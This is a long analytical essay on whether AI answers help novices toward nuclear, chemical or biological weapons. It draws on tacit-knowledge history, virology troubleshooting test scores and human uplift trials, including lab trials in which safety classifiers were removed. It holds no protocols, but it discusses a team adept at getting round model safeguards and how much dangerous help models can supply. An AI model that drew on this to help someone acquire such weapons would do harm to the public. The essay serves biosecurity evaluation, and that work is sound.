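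Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie that covers all of these: knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into explicit form. The words in brackets matter a great deal for a count in bits, because an AI can write down what nobody has bothered to write, but if a skill can't be put into text, no AI answer can convey it.

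### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use historical records and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and making them again would partly require reinventing them.

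The Soviet Union had very good information about the American atomic bomb. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority. Even so, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, copying the design took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

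It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge was a massive effort. Judging what Fuchs's documents were worth would require comparing the Soviet project with how it would have gone without them, rather than with the American project. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Saving a year is considerable uplift from a few pages, even if most of the work remains.

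Pakistan may be a better test of how much skill matters, because it reportedly received material as well as information. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If the reports are right, he writes, the gift seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because the engineers still had to learn how to build one.

He also cites the second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore, which opened in 1952. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers were deliberately trying something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, with novel materials, and so lacked written knowledge of their own designs as well as experience.

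The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that their computer simulations, which could run to a million lines of code, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. But experts have some interest in describing their judgement as irreplaceable, and these experts worked on highly refined weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their findings do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly.

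Dennis reaches a similarly moderate conclusion, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. A government can usually tolerate this because it can try again. A small group with enough money and material for only one attempt may not be able to, so a lack of tacit knowledge could matter more to the attackers that AI companies tend to worry about than it did to the governments in these histories.

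### Biological weapons and Aum Shinrikyo

The case that practical obstacles matter is probably stronger in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She explains that specialised experience is more important in biology because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. She considers the lack of such expertise the greatest barrier to making biological weapons, and finds that programmes rarely achieved the results they expected, however much they spent.

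Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds that past programmes could gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and on the social environment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's, and argues that secrecy makes these constraints worse by restricting how knowledge spreads.

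AI might weaken this obstacle. A member of a secret group can ask an AI why a step failed without bringing in another person, although the company that runs the AI may keep a record of the conversation. But an AI can't make people in a badly run group trust each other or share their results.

*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* supports the argument about experience with a case study of a former Soviet production facility in Kazakhstan. It concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon, because some of the necessary skill exists only in the experience of the people who worked on such weapons.

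Authorities and historians knew very little about these programmes while they were running. Most of the present knowledge emerged after 1991, and the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected only in 1989, according to an Arms Control Association review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Much of the evidence therefore comes from participants' memories years later. The standard of success also matters. A programme that disappointed its generals may still have been able to do serious harm, and an attacker with smaller ambitions may need less skill than an army.

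Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known case outside government. It killed 13 people in 1995 by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, but its biological weapons programme failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties the cult had with both chemical and biological weapons. Its evidence includes extensive interviews with key members, some of whom were on death row at the time, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

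The cult had money, privacy and members with scientific degrees, but its biologists lacked practical experience, according to Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe". Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained in virology, but the cult was mainly trying to use bacteria.

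A later genetic analysis found that the anthrax the cult released in 1993 matched a strain used to vaccinate animals, so the attack might well have failed even if the cult had been skilled enough to do everything else properly. This evidence also comes from only one group, and prisoners under sentence of death may have reasons to play down what they could do.

If Danzig is right about the difference between the two subjects, the same number of leaked bits would provide more uplift in chemistry than in biology. With a recipe, which a leakage measure can count, a trained chemist has most of what the work requires. A beginner in biology with equally good instructions may still have most of the learning to do. Even in chemistry, the cult never reached its planned scale of production, so a recipe that works for a small amount isn't enough there either.

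### The Nth Country Experiment

The best historical evidence for the importance of public information comes from Livermore itself. In 1964 the laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might want the bomb next, by asking recently qualified physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, describes the surviving records, from which the US government has removed nearly all the technical content.

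Two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read only open literature, and the committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing, so that its members' reactions couldn't reveal secrets. After about three years, they had a design so detailed that a machine shop could apparently have made the parts. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited their report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

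The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the design could not keep a capable country from getting one. People like these three could work it out from public information in up to three years. An AI that gave them the design would have revealed little that they could not eventually find themselves, but it would have saved them most of that time. Even three years may be an overestimate, because they chose the harder of two known approaches, which they found more interesting and thought had more potential. Two reviewers at the time pointed out that a government might prefer quick results.

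However, nobody built the weapon. Its test was hypothetical, so the evidence that it would have worked is the opinion of experts who had designed real ones. The report assumed that an Nth country would also need a plant to produce the material, and estimated that a typical one would cost $60 million at the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The experiment showed that these physicists could find a route, but it didn't test the other two factors in the mirror example, which are getting the materials and carrying out the work.

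The three physicists were also more capable than typical novices. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. They had the laboratory's computers and two decades of published research that the wartime designers had lacked, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They also reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their sources may have included some secrets.

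Frank doubted that anyone could pass the secret of the bomb to another country "on a few pieces of paper", and thought that understanding was much harder to transfer. The result is consistent with this, since the three physicists built up their understanding of weapons over years of work rather than getting it from a document. They were probably better able to notice and correct mistakes than someone who had been given the finished design.

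### Skill that people can buy

What counts as tacit knowledge changes as technology improves. Dennis describes the early years of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Companies can also buy particle accelerators without hiring specialists from Berkeley. Someone who can't carry out a procedure may be able to pay a contract laboratory to do it, and then needs to know only what to order.

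This should make leakage a better guide to harm over time. As the chances of getting the materials and doing the work approach 100 per cent, the chance of overall success gets closer to the chance of choosing the right route, which is the part that bits describe best. Computer security may already be near this point for some purposes, because a person who obtains a working program can copy and run it without manual skill.

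But a kit usually replaces skill in only one step. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a beginner has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, with no second attempts. The whole project succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. A kit that makes one step certain raises this to 13 per cent, and the beginner would need kits for six steps to get above 40 per cent. Manufacturers also make kits mainly for procedures that many honest customers want, which may not include the hardest steps of a harmful project.

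Buyers also have to learn to use what they buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that even Iraq, one of the most successful purchasers of nuclear equipment, needed time to develop the skill to operate it and still hadn't solved all its problems when it was defeated in the Gulf War. Hiring a contract laboratory avoids this difficulty, but the laboratory's staff may ask what the work is for, refuse it or report the customer. An attacker who buys skill therefore takes on a new risk of being caught, which doesn't appear in a leakage figure and would rarely appear in an uplift trial.

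### Can AI put troubleshooting into words?

An experienced colleague helps largely by explaining why something went wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tried to measure this kind of help with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* (2025). Each question describes a problem in a lab experiment, and a correct answer identifies the cause or the best next step. About two thirds of the questions include an image. The questions cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but leave out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

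Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322. The filter helps the test measure marginal risk, because a beginner probably wouldn't have found an AI's correct answers with a search engine.

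Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tests openly available models on a revised version of the test, explains that each question lists four to ten statements and that an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Guessing at random whether each statement is true would succeed at most one time in sixteen. The table gives the scores of experts and some leading models.

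| Version of the test | Who answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July 2026 revision | Virologists, on questions in their own fields | 22.1% |
| Before the July 2026 revision | o3 (OpenAI) | 43.8% |
| Before the July 2026 revision | GPT-5.5, before release (OpenAI) | 52.0% |
| Before the July 2026 revision | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | about 54% |
| July 2026 revision, text-only questions | Virologists | 21.1% |
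| July 2026 revision, text-only questions | GLM-5.2, the best of 13 open models | 56.4% |

SecureBio (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than every expert who took the test, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to do so. The figure for GPT-5.6 comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The scores show that models anyone can download now far exceed the experts' score, but not that GLM-5.2 is better than GPT-5.6, because the two versions of the test contain different questions. One company's refusal to give this advice may therefore not make much difference, however useful the advice is to an attacker.

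SecureBio concludes that AI has combined scattered information from papers, online forums and patents into knowledge that people used to consider tacit. This is a good argument about relational tacit knowledge, because if an AI trained mostly on text can supply something experts regard as a matter of experience, then it could be put into text.

The test can't show the same for physical skill, because every question has a written answer that experts agreed on, which excludes anything they couldn't put into words. The experts' low scores also suggest that answering VCT questions and succeeding in a laboratory are rather different abilities. A virologist who gets 22 per cent of the questions right may still run experiments successfully by trying again, consulting colleagues and noticing things that nobody mentioned. SecureBio's explanation is that the answers record a consensus among a few virologists,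 which leading models identify better than individual experts do.

Asking the right question also takes skill. SecureBio accepts that a beginner may not know enough to describe a problem in such detail, but replies that manuals, tutorials and AI models can get them to the point where they need expert advice. That is plausible for problems a beginner can see. But the expert who wrote each question already knew which details mattered and included them. A beginner who hasn't noticed that something is contaminated, for example, won't mention it, and the AI will have to guess or ask.

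SecureBio says that the VCT doesn't measure hazard as such, and Reflection AI says that the test doesn't directly assess laboratory success or how much a model improves a user's results. Answering those questions requires trials in which people do laboratory work. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether an AI that matched their own performance would make them more productive, almost all expected large gains, but none was using one for their work at the time.

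### Two views of tacit knowledge, and what bits can count

If tacit knowledge is only information that nobody has written down, a leakage measure can include much of it. A tester could record how strongly an attacker believes each possible answer to a troubleshooting question before and after consulting an AI. A VCT question with ten statements could yield up to about ten bits, compared with two for a question with four equally likely options. The VCT question would also come closer than a test of facts to what people need in a laboratory.

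Even then, a tester can write questions only about things that somebody knows are important. Any test the early builders wrote would have left out the laser's short lead. An AI that suggested a design with a short lead would have helped a newcomer considerably without changing the newcomer's beliefs about anything the test covered.

If a skill can't be conveyed in text, the attacker has to practise, and high leakage will overstate what a beginner can do. Text may still help the attacker acquire the skill. A cycling instructor can't put balance into words but can tell a pupil what to try next, and the pupil may learn sooner. Suppose the amateur would normally spoil forty discs of glass before learning to grind one reliably, and an AI's comments on each failure reduce this to twenty. A trial could measure that reduction by recording attempts or time, but there is no obvious set of possible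 answers over which to count the bits.

The historical cases don't show how large such savings are. The engineers and scientists in them had documents, and some had excellent colleagues, but none could describe each failure to a patient adviser who had read most of the published literature. Given the VCT scores, such an adviser would probably have saved them some time. The scores are much weaker evidence that it would have replaced the years of practice, and no evidence that it would have produced the materials.

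Whether text can supply a physical skill also depends on who or what reads it. A control program for a grinding machine is text that would be useless to most amateurs. But an amateur who owned the machine could load the program and get a finished mirror without learning to grind, so for that person the file would supply nearly all of the execution factor.

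## How much do AI answers help novices on written and computer tasks?

Answering a question or writing a plan doesn't require scarce materials or steady hands, so two of the three factors in the mirror example mostly don't matter in trials that test people on paper or on a screen. Success in these trials depends on working out what to write, so this is where bits should be most likely to predict uplift.

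*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology tasks. AI access raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the success rate. The risk ratio, which divides one success rate by the other, is closer to 3.5, and the difference between the rates is about 12 percentage points.

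### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

Ten of the participants had backgrounds mostly outside science, such as English literature, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did long coding tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without. The time limits ran from an hour and a half to 13 hours. People assigned to use AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These were leading models in mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

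On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described earlier, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, they scored 10.4 and 41.3 per cent. The scores without AI were low partly because SecureBio had removed questions from the virology test that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Without that filter, the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it would probably be smaller.

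Experts took four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The novices beat the experts' scores of 22.2 per cent on the virology test and 31.0 per cent on the pathogen test. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against the novices' 25.3. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison shows only that novices with AI can outscore experts on these questions when the experts have less time.

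The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The best model alone scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the novices' score with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5 per cent alone and the novices scored 42.2 per cent with AI. So some of the correct information that the models could supply did not reach the novices' final answers. The novices may have asked the wrong questions or distrusted correct answers. About half of them expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers.

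This is a problem for leakage measures that use a language model as the questioner, such as the one by Glukhov and colleagues. The model may extract more from the replies than a person would, so the leakage figure may overstate what a novice learns.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. This is weak evidence that people add something to the models. There were only 18 questions, so the novices' score looks like five right answers, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

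### When the comparison group already has the key paper

AI made no detectable difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task. People without AI scored 58.2 per cent and people with it scored 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it.

If they are right, much of the help that AI gave elsewhere may have come from finding and selecting information. It would also be a real example of the problem with public facts, that the measured benefit of an answer depends on what the person has already read. The explanation is plausible, but only 15 people took this task, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so they had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part.

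The small sample affects the other results too. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score was 16.7 per cent without AI and 77.8 per cent with it. With 15 participants, those figures are consistent with one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it. On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Ten people gave all the answers to the 206 written questions. Each worked both with and without AI, which is a good way to allow for differences in ability but can't show whether another ten people would benefit as much. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which would tend to make the gain larger than an ordinary novice's. Most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out,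 but also little reason to persist with a difficult search when they had no AI.

The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference. In 89.6 per cent of cases, Zhang and colleagues found no sign in participants' notes that they had trouble getting round them. I would not be able to put much weight on the exact percentage,

 because the same automatic coding of the notes also found refusals by a model among 22 per cent of people working without AI, who had no model to refuse them.

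### Two planning studies from the GPT-4 period

Earlier trials asked people to plan an attack, and found little or no benefit from AI. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three role-played malicious groups in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Most teams were meant to include a strategist and someone with experience in biology, so they weren't pure novices.

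Four biologists and four security specialists graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The average was 3.52 for teams with only the internet and 3.30 for teams with a model (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues estimate that their trial could have detected a difference of about one point. Their figures imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. An extra team skilled at getting round safeguards wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24, but from its chat logs this appears to be because it read the scientific literature carefully. Fewer experts graded that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

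The models' refusals may also explain part of the result. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that teams went back to searching the web. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and provides little evidence of how much they could have helped without those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience each did five written research tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. A specialist from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the grades.

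In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI notes that total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome. OpenAI also says the trial could detect only very large effects. By the usual calculation, a single one-sided test with 25 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the correction lowers that chance.

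OpenAI argues that such corrections guard against false alarms, but that in a safety test a missed danger may do more harm. This is a reasonable argument for setting a different standard before a trial starts, but it would be a less convincing reason to change the standard afterwards. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought both studies so limited that they were more useful for designing better research than for drawing firm conclusions.

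Better models probably explain part of why Zhang and colleagues found more positive results, but the trials also differ in their tasks, their participants and the time allowed. OpenAI's tasks took people only 20 to 30 minutes each. These studies don't show how much of the difference in results came from the models alone.

### Trials run by AI developers

By July 2025, few developers were reporting trials of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies by a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI's GPT-4 study was by then eighteen months old.)

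In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans on the key steps. Anthropic reports that people using its Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the comparison group and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures. Trials with groups this small can reliably detect only large effects, and their estimates of the effects they detect tend to be too high.

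Removing the safeguards makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model can do, but the result describes a different system from the one the public uses. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage with safety filters in place, so a high score in Anthropic's trial and a low leakage figure for the released model could both be correct.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its safety tests, also describes 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte's staff wrote and outside experts graded. Anthropic used the model alone as a stand-in for a novice with AI. This probably overstates what a novice would achieve, because novices with AI often scored below the models in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 each outperformed experts on 17 of the questions, so this test did not distinguish them, although people wrote better plans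 with Opus 4. Anthropic considers the scores on the 33 questions unreliable because humans graded the answers.

In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported two further trials, one on virology protocols and one on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card, reports that participants in the protocol trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page, gives an average of 11.6 for a group with only the internet. On these second-hand figures, the internet-only group made about 2.7 times as many critical failures as the group with Mythos Preview.

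*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the company's threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. But it asks Anthropic to expand its tests with people, because the current evaluations are likely to be too shallow for more powerful models.

### Right answers in bits

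Most of these trials score whether a person ends up with the right answer, which is close to what a leakage measure scores. For a question with one correct reply, the same two success rates can produce either an uplift figure or a number of bits. The table does this for three of the tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, assuming that each person's belief in the right answer equals their group's average score.

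| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Log ratio (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 2.44 | 0.68 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 1.99 | 0.82 |
| Best coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 2.22 | 1.73 |

IIL ranks the tasks in the same order as the difference in success does, while the plain log ratio ranks the task with the smallest difference first. This somewhat supports Glukhov and colleagues' decision to weight by the posterior, but three tasks are too few to show that IIL and the difference in success generally rank tasks the same way.

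Average IIL depends heavily on the assumption about beliefs. If 27.7 per cent of people became certain of the right answer on the virology test and everyone else lost all belief in it, average IIL would be 1.19 bits instead of 0.68, with the same number of correct answers. Participants reported their confidence every half hour, but they were badly overconfident, and certainty about a wrong answer does not raise IIL. When people with AI said they were 100 per cent sure, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people without it.

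### Which mistakes ruin a plan

Some answers in a plan matter much more than others. Suppose the amateur's plan for a telescope mirror involves ten choices, each between two equally likely options. A mistake in any of the first nine wastes an afternoon, but a mistake in the tenth cracks the glass. An AI that settles the first nine choices provides nine bits and leaves the chance of a cracked mirror at 50 per cent, while an AI that settles only the tenth provides one bit and removes that risk.

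A plan's grader has to judge which mistakes are like the tenth, so the grading rules partly serve as a gain function. In OpenAI's study, a person who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, however accurate they were. A leakage measure that added up the bits for each step would have counted those advanced steps too.

Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational grades by multiplying them and taking the square root. One team with a language model got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because its plan relied on mistaken biological assumptions. Its combined score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88. Even this rule penalizes fatal errors only lightly, because the scale starts at 1. A biologically unworkable plan with flawless operations would score 3, the same as a plan with significant flaws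 in both.

Counting critical failures has a different weakness. If one critical failure is enough to ruin an attempt, a plan with four fails just as a plan with twelve does, unless the attacker can find and correct them. The important measure is then the share of plans with no critical failures. If failures occurred independently at the reported average rates, about one in 70 plans made with Mythos Preview would have none, compared with roughly one in 700 for Opus 4.6 and one in 100,000 for the internet alone. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest fall in the average number of failures could accompany a very large rise in the number of sound plans.

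Longer answers may also earn higher grades without being more useful. OpenAI suspected that this had inflated its completeness scores, because language models write down details that a person searching the web may find but not bother to record. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote about 38 more words per response and wrote slightly less clearly.

A grade is still an expert's prediction about a plan that nobody has carried out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests make it plausible that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons, but don't provide strong evidence that it can. It also concludes that settling the question will probably require trials of physical work.

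## How much do AI answers help novices in a laboratory?

Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of AI help with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Earlier laboratory studies were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

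Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone without laboratory practice who may know a fair amount of biology.

### Five harmless tasks

Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials that don't combine into anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up exercise in pipetting tiny volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA.

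Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Nobody taught them to use the equipment, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before assessment, so the people judging success didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, against five with only the internet. The table gives the results, with success rates from the authors' own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

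| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

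AI came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059). The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct them for having tested several tasks, so I would call this evidence suggestive at best.

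 Still, it is the best single sign in the trial that AI helped.

Few people finished all three core tasks, partly because the chances of finishing each one multiply, as Active Site points out. But success also clustered in the same people, as with the practised glassworkers in the mirror example. Of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, five had also finished the cloning task, compared with only 18 per cent of the whole group.

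Because so few people completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached every step except the last one in cloning. These results aren't independent evidence that AI helped, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and people could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. One early lead can therefore show up many times. In a statistical model of how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

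Hong and colleagues used another model to pool success on all five tasks, and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It is still reasonable to conclude that AI probably helped a little and probably didn't triple novices' chances of success.

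### Did heavier users do better?

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and the total text they generated ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The number of tokens per session did not clearly predict success in cell culture. Each standard deviation of extra use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. If AI answers helped by conveying information, one might expect people who received more answers to do better.

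Hong and colleagues think this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings more success. The interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion, since it includes both a moderate drop in the odds of success and more than a doubling. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

Tokens measure the length of a text, like the three million bits in the optics textbook, rather than information in the sense that matters here. A long wrong answer uses as many tokens as a long right one. The token result therefore counts against judging danger by the volume of text, but no serious leakage measure does that.

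Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were a better predictor of success, and each additional standard deviation roughly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.91, interval 1.24 to 2.94). The test came at the end of the study and not all participants took it, but the result fits the general impression that differences between people mattered at least as much as access to AI.

Both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource, including any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. That is plausible, but the comparison is slightly biased against AI because people's answers could be split among several models. The AI group used language models more than any single website. People may also misjudge which resources helped them.

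Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped.

### Unskilled hands or wrong answers?

The results for individual tasks fit poorly with the view that text can't teach practical skill. On that view, the models' answers had the biology right, but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge to use them. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates for each core task to decide how many people to recruit. The table compares those assumptions with the actual results.

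| Task | Assumed, internet only → with AI | Assumed gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 21 points | 6 points |

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, where they had expected it to help least because the work depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They had expected it to help most with cloning, part of which people can solve on a screen, but it made no visible difference.

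Cell culture also proved easier without AI than many people would have guessed. Using the internet and their own repeated attempts, 55 per cent of the novices learned the task. Hong and colleagues describe this rate as much higher than anticipated, but they had planned for 53 per cent, so they must have had some other expectation in mind. They say the result challenges the belief that people must learn such techniques from a mentor.

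Among people who succeeded at the pipetting exercise, the median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without. In cell culture, it was three with AI and four without. Needing less practice is the kind of saving described earlier, but the evidence for it here is thin, especially for pipetting, where Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in attempts.

The cloning task tests more directly whether people lacked skill or information. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of seventeen before they did any work by hand. According to the original analysis, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. Of the 60 people with AI who requested anything, 56 had apparently asked for the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so the main obstacle appeared to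 be manual skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They found that many people had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. Only the other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

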